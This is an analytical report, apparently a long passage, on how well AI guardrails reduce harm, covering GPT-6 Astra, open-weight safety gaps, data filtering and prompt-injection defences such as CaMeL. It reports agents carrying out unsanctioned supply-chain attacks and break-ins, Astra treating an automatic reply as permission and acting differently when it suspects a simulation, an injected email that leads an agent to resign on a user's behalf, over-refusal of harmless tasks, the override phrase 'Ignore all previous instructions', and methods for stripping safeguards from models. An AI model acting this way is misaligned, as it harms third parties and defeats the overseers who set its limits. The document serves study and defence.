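OpenAI decided in September 2026 to limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists further precautions, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of its tool-use sessions. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports large improvements on the company's easy, medium and hard challenges, but Astra still solved none in the hardest category.

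OpenAI says that Astra resists jailbreaks substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra may therefore be a real instance of the invented example, with a lower σ and a higher *L*. We can't tell from the jailbreak claim whether expected harm rose or fell. Limiting access also helps, by reducing the number of people who can attempt the most damaging misuse.

### Harm without a malicious user

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra also have to stop the model from taking harmful actions that nobody requested. The formula for malicious users leaves this out, so expected harm needs a second term,

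*R* × *u* × *m* × *L*ᵤ,

where *R* is the number of times people set an agent to work, *u* is the share of those runs in which it begins a harmful action that nobody requested, *m* is the share of those actions that the guardrails miss, and *L*ᵤ is the average loss from each one they miss. A chatbot can do only limited damage this way because it produces text. An agent with tools can run code, send messages and open accounts, so giving agents more tools and more work can increase this harm even if no user is malicious.

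This has already happened outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists several more incidents from 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government Medicare statistics website and accessed non-public files.

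AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models do this (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). It gave models difficult hacking exercises with a list of permitted targets. In most scenarios, the model began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the computers, websites and people that the tested model dealt with, so it could not reach anything real.

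Souly and colleagues looked for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. Astra tried to deliver such code to an outside software project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some of the other runs ended before the model could finish an attack it had begun, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

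These percentages describe how the models behaved, not how often OpenAI's finished product would cause harm. Souly and colleagues switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are meant to block this kind of activity before it starts. They therefore measured the formula's *u* for one kind of scenario, but not *m*. If the classifiers stopped 99% of these attacks (an invented figure), about 0.3% of Astra's runs would still end in an attempt to deliver malicious code.

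Astra began these attacks about 4.6 times as often as Sol. If that ratio held in real use and everything else stayed the same, the guardrail's miss rate would have to be about 4.6 times lower with Astra to keep expected harm at Sol's level.

There is good reason to doubt that the ratio would hold. Astra often noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. It did so more often than the older models, which may explain part of the increase. But its reasons were not always sound. It once dismissed a file's digital fingerprint as fake for being 63 characters long, when it had the correct 64. In some runs it attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

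Some of the behaviour was also easy to reduce. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early tests, Astra carried out the most severe kind of attack in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 runs, or about 8%. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but that is still a high failure rate for an explicit rule.

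Asking for permission did not reliably stop Astra either. In the same ten scenarios, without the added sentence, it asked at least once in 82% of runs, while the older models never asked. Each request received an automatic reply telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval.

OpenAI reports that, across its own alignment tests, Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. This is compatible with AISI's result, because a model can break fewer rules in ordinary work and still go further when a task is hard and every permitted approach has failed. OpenAI's tests probably give a better idea of *u* across ordinary use, and AISI's of *u* in one dangerous situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

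### Better models also help defenders

A model that can find flaws in software can also help the software's owners repair them before anyone attacks, so greater capability can lower *L* as well as raise it. The argument from rising stakes accounts only for the increase. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* argues that whichever side equips its people faster will have the advantage.

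Defenders have started to do this. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes a broader programme to use such models for cyber defence across the public sector. Anthropic also gave some of the largest technology companies early access to its Mythos model so they could find flaws in their software.

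In the invented example, defences would not have to improve much to cancel the rise in expected harm. If they prevented a third of the damage from each successful attack, expected harm would return to £1 million.

It is much harder to say how much real defences have reduced losses. We don't know how many serious flaws remain after the thousand repairs, or how many of the repaired flaws attackers would have used. Organisations also have to install the repairs, and many are slow to do it. The NCSC now advises them to install repairs within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot repair or monitor.

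Haigh's caveat is somewhat encouraging, because he said the Zero Energy test provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said that the tools and standards that can protect the country already exist. If he is right, much of the rise in *L* is avoidable, at least in cybersecurity. Defenders have a harder task in biology, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software fix, which companies can send around the world in a day.

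### Counting only the added loss

Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of marginal risk provides another reply, that only harm beyond what other tools already allow should count. Suppose an attacker whom the guardrail blocks turns to the next best tool and causes an expected loss of *B*. With the model available, total expected harm is

*N* × [σ*L* + (1 − σ)*B*].

Without the model it would be *N* × *B*, if the same number of people would attack anyway. The difference, which is the harm the model adds, is

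*N* × σ × (*L* − *B*).

We can add *B* to the earlier example. Suppose the next best tool is much worse than the model in the first year (*B* = £2,000) but nearly as good in the second (*B* = £45,000). The harm that the model adds then falls from £800,000 to £150,000, even though *N* × σ × *L* rises by half. This reply can therefore reverse the conclusion for a developer deciding how strict its guardrail should be.

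In the same example, the developer's share of the expected harm shrinks because the rest of the harm grows, not because society has become safer. Total expected harm rises from £2.8 million to about £135 million, since nearly everyone the guardrail blocks now has a good alternative.

How much a leading model adds therefore depends on how far other tools lag behind it. According to the Cipher Brief, some outside experts argued in 2026 that the newest models were not a wholly new cybersecurity threat. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time AISI tested it on Zero Energy, so Astra had a large advantage over at least one recent model. That advantage may not last long. AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, and the NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

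## What do guardrails prevent when capable models can be downloaded?

The guardrails on GPT-6 Astra will matter less once anyone can download a model with the same abilities. Whoever downloads a model can run it without classifiers or account monitoring, and can undo its refusal training by changing the weights.

The developer also loses the ability to correct mistakes. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and repair it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model or make people install a repair. Only one person needs to remove the safeguards, because they can then share the altered copy.

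People still have good reasons to want such models. AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

### The same model with and without its safeguards

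*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures the safety gap of open-weight models, which it defines as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model as its developer released it and the same model with its safeguards removed.

They measured each model's accuracy and compliance separately and multiplied the two. The ideal test would ask each model for help with realistic attacks and have experts check the answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. Accuracy, *a*, is measured on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. These questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance, *c*, is the share of 1,111 openly dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model agrees to answer. A language model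 judged whether each reply complied.

They removed the safeguards in two ways. The first was to train the model further on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The second, refusal ablation, edits the weights to suppress an internal pattern associated with refusing, and requires no training.

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so the safety gap is roughly

*G* = *a* × (*c*₁ − *c*₀),

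where *c*₀ is compliance before the removal and *c*₁ is compliance after it. In the biology tests on Meta's Llama 3 series, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. The table applies the formula to the smallest and largest models, assuming that compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both.

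| | 1 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Effective capability with safeguards | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Effective capability without safeguards | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Safety gap | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With safeguards, effective capability stayed roughly constant as the models grew, because the larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. A developer who tested only the released versions would have found almost no increase in danger. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same widening gap between capability with and without safeguards in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, which they tested from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

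By this definition, the safety gap is widest for a model that has extensive knowledge and refuses every dangerous request, so a wider gap does not mean that the safeguards have become worse. For a hosted model, the gap is closer to a measure of what the guardrail blocks, while for an open-weight model it measures what anyone can gain by removing the safeguards. Since removing them takes little effort at any model size, the prevention gap grows with the model's knowledge.

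Dombrowski and colleagues name three main limits of their study. They tested only two model families. Those models had light safeguards, so the result might differ for models designed to resist alteration, though later research found those designs brittle too. The study also multiplies accuracy by compliance as a proxy for danger, which will overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

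A model that knew no biology would still get about 25% of the questions right by guessing among four options. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. The smallest Llama model's 55% accuracy may therefore reflect little knowledge of biology, in which case knowledge grew faster with model size than the table suggests.

Removing the safeguards can also damage the model. Further training to remove them typically lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. Refusal ablation caused almost no such loss, but Dombrowski and colleagues lacked the hardware to try it on the largest Llama model.

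### How long a hosted guardrail can delay access

This matters for the most dangerous capabilities mainly because open-weight models are quickly catching up with hosted ones, at least in cybersecurity. In its July analysis, AISI compared two recent Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier hosted models. It used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

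| Open-weight model | Short tasks | 32-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Matches Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Matches Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Matches Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI's headline figure, a lag of four to seven months, is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks.

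The safeguards on these models barely hindered AISI. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as a few months behind the leading models in ability but far behind in safety.

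A hosted model's guardrails can therefore keep a capability out of reach for, at most, roughly the length of the lag. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June. Even if nobody had jailbroken Opus 4.6, its guardrails would have kept its level of skill on short hacking tasks from the public for only about four months.

A better guardrail cannot make up for a much shorter lag before an equally capable open-weight model appears. Suppose attackers would do £1 million of harm a month with a new hosted model if it had no guardrail, and that they all switch to the open-weight model as soon as it appears. A guardrail that blocks 90% of the harm for eight months, the middle of AISI's earlier range, prevents £7.2 million of it. One that blocks 99% lets through only a tenth as much harm each month, but over five and a half months, the middle of the newer range, it prevents about £5.4 million.

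Some attackers will not switch to open-weight models at once, and others will never learn that they could. Besides preventing some harm directly, the delay before these models catch up gives defenders time to prepare, which is how AISI treats it. A few months may be enough for a software company to find and fix many of the flaws that an open-weight model could later exploit, but it is probably far too little time to prepare for a new biological threat.

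The lag could also lengthen again. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match them. AISI and its American counterpart then tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking. If open-weight models match Astra sometime in 2027, as the NCSC expects, the lag will have been about four to sixteen months.

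These estimates cover only cybersecurity, and AISI warns against applying them to other fields. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited a more general lag of six to twelve months.

Fine-tuning on a guarded model's answers can also increase an unguarded model's harmful capabilities. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found this in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), and the effect was larger when the guarded model was more capable. Progress in hosted models may therefore help shorten the lag even if their guardrails never fail.

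### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Before any refusal training, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This defence is particularly attractive for open-weight models because it doesn't depend on the developer controlling how people run the model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Software searched the training documents for a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8% of the main collection. In the other version, a classifier also reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did no better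 than chance on biology questions designed to rule out shortcuts such as comparing the options, and they showed no loss of ability in other subjects.

The filtered models were also much harder to alter than models with other safeguards, which people can usually undo within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Stephen Casper, who co-led the research, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

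That now looks too strong. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of those 10,000-step training runs would cost about $50. That price applies only to an attacker who already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, which many would-be attackers don't. Still, filtering raised the amount of training required more than tenfold without making it expensive.

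Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but none of the combinations of safeguards they tested withstood further training combined with supplied passages. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model. This is a fair reply for a single fact, but less convincing for a long project in which the model has to combine many sources.

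Filtering also seems to work better for some dangers than for others. O'Brien and colleagues think it suits precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, as in parts of biology. It has worked poorly against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no special facts. Hacking ability is probably hard to filter out too, because much of it depends on general programming skill that developers want their models to have.

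### What the protein models showed

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied models that learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins. Scientists use such models to predict how mutations will affect a protein, but the models might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers typically release the models' weights, and their usual safeguard is to filter the training data. Scale AI, a data company, and several research groups had already reported that harmful knowledge may persist in models such as Evo 2 despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. Nobody outside Evo 2's developers had an unfiltered copy to compare it with, so it was hard to tell how much of this knowledge the filter had removed.

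Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training filtered and unfiltered models at the same sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They removed viral proteins from the filtered models' training data. One test scored how closely each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. The table shows how much the score improved between the smallest and largest models.

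| | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Filtered | +0.071 | +0.231 |

As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but just as much on other proteins. The filter therefore became a more effective safeguard with size, because it kept more viral knowledge out of larger models. Most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, so the filter may be much less effective against other viruses.

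Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this cost $47 to $79. AISI calls data filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable".

The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Retraining a model a hundred times larger than their largest would cost up to about $8,000 if the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, and more than $50,000 if it rose as steeply as it did between their models of 150 million and 650 million parameters. Either sum would deter some individuals but not a well-funded group, and no one has tested whether the trend continues that far.

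Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so the differences between model sizes are less certain. They also measured how well the models predict features of viral proteins, not how much harm anyone could do with those predictions. They did not look for ways to restore the missing ability that need fewer resources, such as giving a model viral sequences as it works.

The results are more encouraging for controls on the data itself. The models learned little about the missing viral families from other proteins, so an attacker needed the removed sequences to restore the ability. If those sequences were hard to get, the low price of computing would matter much less. But most of the relevant sequences are already public, so such controls would mainly help with data not yet published.

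## Which measures could narrow the gap without a better guardrail?

Some measures don't depend on judging every user request, so they don't require a guardrail that is better at recognising harm. A developer can filter the training data. A company can also limit what an agent is able to do, keep untrusted text from influencing the agent's plans, check users' identities, or reduce what attackers gain when they succeed.

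### Patches and safer languages

The history of programming languages gives one reason to try something other than better guardrails. Much of the world's older software is written in C and C++, which let a program write to memory without checking that it stays within the space set aside. If a program sets aside room for a name of 20 characters and an attacker types 200, the extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory. If that includes data that control the program, the attacker may be able to take over the program.

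*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers tried for decades to protect programs from memory faults, with little success. These faults still account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Programmers can avoid almost all of them by using a language such as Rust, Go or Python, which normally stops a program from writing outside its allocated memory, though other kinds of bugs remain.

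They can also check unsafe code with extraordinary care, but this is expensive. Williams-King and colleagues cite estimates that ordinary professional software has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, and that NASA spent about $30 million a year to reduce this to 0.01 in one 400,000-line program. At that rate, the program would have about 4 bugs instead of at least 6,000.

Williams-King and colleagues see refusal training as another series of patches. They write that for 22 months, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" was enough to override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models. They predict that attackers will keep winning until someone finds more principled defences. Classifiers have since made some attacks take far more effort, so patches have worked better than the comparison suggests, at least against requests for help with weapons.

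The comparison also fails at its most important point, because nobody has a safer language to switch to. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains why using the example of a common attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor can type a command of their own. Sending the command and the text separately prevents this, because the database then never treats the text as a command. This fix works because a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model handles everything in its prompt the same way, by predicting the next token.

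Users also often want a model to act on what it reads, for instance by following the instructions on a form, so a strict separation inside the model, if anyone could build one, would make it less useful. Separation would not help against jailbreaks, because those come from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. The lesson from memory safety therefore applies at most to prompt injection, and even there developers have to build the separation around the model.

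### Stopping actions instead of judging text

An agent can't delete a file or send an email without calling other software, and that software can block the call. Amer and colleagues contrast their guards with monitors, which follow a program's actions as they happen and can stop it before the next one. The developer's policy defines the forbidden sequences of actions. If it forbids a sequence, it also forbids every longer sequence that begins with it, since later actions can't undo the violation.

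They prove that an exact monitor, one that stops every forbidden sequence and nothing else, exists if and only if some program can always determine whether the policy forbids a given finite sequence. Given such a program, the monitor runs it on the actions so far plus the next one. Conversely, anyone with an exact monitor can check a sequence by feeding it to the monitor one action at a time. The policy forbids the sequence if the monitor stops it at any point.

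When the policy is a list of harmful actions, the monitor only has to check whether the next action is on the list. Unlike a guard, it doesn't have to predict from a program's text whether the program will delete a user's files, because it can wait until the program tries. But the developer must be able to list the harmful actions, and the monitor must be able to see and stop every action. Amer and colleagues warn that programs sometimes leak information through unmonitored channels, so a developer has to check each system to confirm that the monitor can see and stop everything the program does.

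Suppose a company's monitor lets its email agent send messages only to addresses inside the company.

| What the agent tries to do | Monitor | Harmful? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send the user's tax documents to a stranger | Blocks | Yes |
| Send a contract to a new customer | Blocks | No |
| Send the chief executive a resignation letter the user never wanted | Allows | Yes |
| Send meeting notes to a colleague | Allows | No |

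The monitor enforces the rule perfectly in all four cases, but in two of them the rule gives the wrong result. The resignation letter comes from a real test described in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company's automated attacker planted an email in the inbox of someone using Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead.

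To enforce a rule against unwanted resignation letters, the monitor would have to judge a message's content. Amer and colleagues prove that if the violation is delivering a forbidden text, and no program can decide which texts are forbidden, then no monitor is exact. It may still be possible to stop a later action. For example, if a false email persuades the accounts department to pay a fraudster, the bank's software can hold the first payment to a new account.

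Rules can also limit how much a deceived agent can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so software caps the refunds. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a check either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission. OpenAI says filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, which resemble ordinary business email. One such attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked in half of the tests.

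Monitoring closes the gap for actions that are always wrong and easy to list. For other actions, whoever writes the rules has to solve the problem instead. Monitoring barely helps with a chatbot that has no tools, because its only action is delivering text.

### Plans that untrusted text cannot change

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a design that adds the missing separation between data and instructions in the system around the model. It extends an idea published by the programmer Simon Willison in 2023, dividing an agent's work between two language models. Suppose a user asks an email agent to find the latest invoice and send the amount due to the accountant. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the first model, the planner, reads only this trusted request and turns it into a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and sends it to the accountant.

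Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program. To extract the amount, it gives the invoice to the second, quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the planner never reads. A hidden instruction in the invoice to send the user's tax files to a stranger may fool the second model, but that model can only return a wrong amount. The program has no step that sends tax files, and the invoice can't add one.

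A wrong amount can also do damage, so CaMeL has a second protection. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the first protection on its own in groups of agents that work together. For each model and set-up, they ran 949 tasks containing a prompt injection. The table shows the share of those tasks in which the attack succeeded.

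| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. One agent fetched the details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the details to an outsider. The group was insecure even though each agent was secure by itself. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, sends instructions and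 data between agents separately, and its interpreter enforces the separation.

These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any help, so the zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. But untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the program follows, and the current interpreter sometimes loses track of which values depend on untrusted data.

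The main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Most failures occurred because the planner had to fix the plan before seeing any data, so the agent could not add a step when something unexpected happened. The drop from CaMeL was smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 points, and Multi-CaMeL added less than one point. Five models are too few to be sure of a trend, but the defence seems to reduce task completion less when the model is more capable.

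Other designs make a similar trade-off. Those in one collection, which Willison quotes, prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" to limit what an injection can do.

CaMeL's second protection, label tracking, is harder to use well. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% with separation alone. Adding the normal version of label tracking only reduced this to 23.1%, because it lost the labels on some values. A strict version stopped every attack, but according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write in real settings than in a test.

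*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found the same tension. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against one model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested without policies but saw almost no successful attacks, so the two tests probably used different kinds of attack. In the reruns, a newer design called RANDORI achieved near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness.

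Even the newer designs fail when a user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, such as making the payment it describes. The document's instructions then have the user's authority, so separating data from instructions can't help. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that much the same cases remained unsolved in four independent systems, and treats them as a limit of the whole approach.

CaMeL closes much of the gap in prompt injection for tasks that an agent can plan in advance. It does not help against jailbreaks or other misuse by the user, because the planner is designed to follow the user's instructions.

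### Checking who is asking

If a provider can't tell from a request's text whether an intruder sent it, it can vet its users instead. *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (Axios, April 2026) contrasts two ways of doing this. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI added tiers of access that verified cyber defenders could apply for.

OpenAI's programme is now part of its Daybreak security products. The table shows what each tier offers, according to OpenAI.

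| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Intended work | Reviewing and repairing code | Ranking vulnerabilities, analysing malware, checking repairs | Authorised break-in tests, vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
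| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access after separate approval |

OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

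The possible benefit is large. In the example of 990 owners and 10 intruders, suppose that 80% of the owners get approval but only 5% of the intruders do. If the provider answers only approved users, it helps 792 owners and, on average, half an intruder. The share of answers that go to intruders falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,600, with no improvement in the guardrail. (The percentages are invented, and OpenAI has not published real ones.)

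The other 198 owners get nothing. An independent researcher can't apply for Daybreak Red, however skilled, and people who can't afford a paid plan or are under 18 can't get individual access. Approved users may not use the programme on behalf of customers, which excludes some small security firms. Applicants also give up some privacy, since they have to prove their identity to the company. Approval doesn't by itself include "zero data retention", an arrangement for customers who don't want OpenAI to store their data. This could matter to someone who works with a client's unrepaired flaws.

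OpenAI's rules restrict users to systems that they own or have permission to test, but an identity check can't confirm that each request complies. A verified employee might attack a rival, and a thief might take over a verified account, which is presumably why OpenAI requires the security key. Verified access therefore moves the gap from the classifier to the approval process. This is an improvement if people are easier to check than requests, but only as long as attackers can't download an equally capable model.

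### Making attacks cost more than they earn

Vassilev's advice, as NIST presents it, has three parts: constant red-teaming, continuous updates, and limited damage with quick recovery when an attack succeeds. A simple model shows how they work together. Suppose it costs an attacker *C* to find a method that works, each success earns *v*, and the method succeeds *k* times before the developer repairs the weakness. The attack pays only if

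*k* × *v* > *C*.

If the method costs £50,000 to find and each success earns £2,000, the attacker needs more than 25 successes to profit. If the developer repairs the weakness after 10, the attacker loses £30,000. Red-teaming raises *C* by removing the easier weaknesses, quick updates lower *k*, and limits on damage usually lower *v*. Three moderate changes, doubling *C* and halving both *k* and *v*, would cut the attacker's return per pound spent to an eighth.

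However, *k* counts successes in every system where the attack works. Vassilev notes that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in others that share it. Attackers with political aims may also not care whether an attack is profitable. NIST's stated goal is for the cost of an attack to exceed attackers' *resources*, and when the attacker is a government, that is much harder than making attacks unprofitable. Automated attack tools may also lower *C* unless defenders use them first.

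OpenAI is trying to do that. It trained a language model to attack its browser agent by trial and error. The attacking model can test an attack in a simulator before settling on it, and can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. The model found attacks that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that no human tester had reported. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist these attacks, but its account doesn't include attack success rates from before and after.

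These measures are expensive. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), from GAO, Congress's audit office, says that safeguards need continuous development and significant resources, while developers' incentives favour performance over security. NIST's approach accepts the gap and tries to make exploiting it take more resources than it is worth, so it protects people only as long as the work is funded.

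### Whether anyone can solve prompt injection

The NCSC and OpenAI both doubt that better models and guardrails can close the gap. David C thinks attacks on language models "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that attacks on databases can be. He calls a language model "inherently confusable", meaning that an attacker can always hope to trick it into using its powers on the attacker's behalf. He therefore wants ordinary software to constrain what the system can do, and cites CaMeL as an early example. He also recommends that a model reading someone's text have only that person's privileges.

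In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved, and that firm guarantees are "challenging". This is compatible with CaMeL's results, because a browser agent often has to see a page before it can tell where to click next, which makes it poorly suited to a plan written in advance. OpenAI hopes users will eventually trust an agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. It also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person, though it says using one won't always be practical or affordable.

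The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can fix its agent. The objection has some merit, since OpenAI advises users to stay logged out of sites the agent doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions. But OpenAI has also built its own checks, such as the one on outgoing information.

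The Decoder also argues that the flaw makes it hard to justify using agents for banking or confidential documents. David C similarly advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. If developers ignore this, he expects trouble like past attacks on databases. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins.
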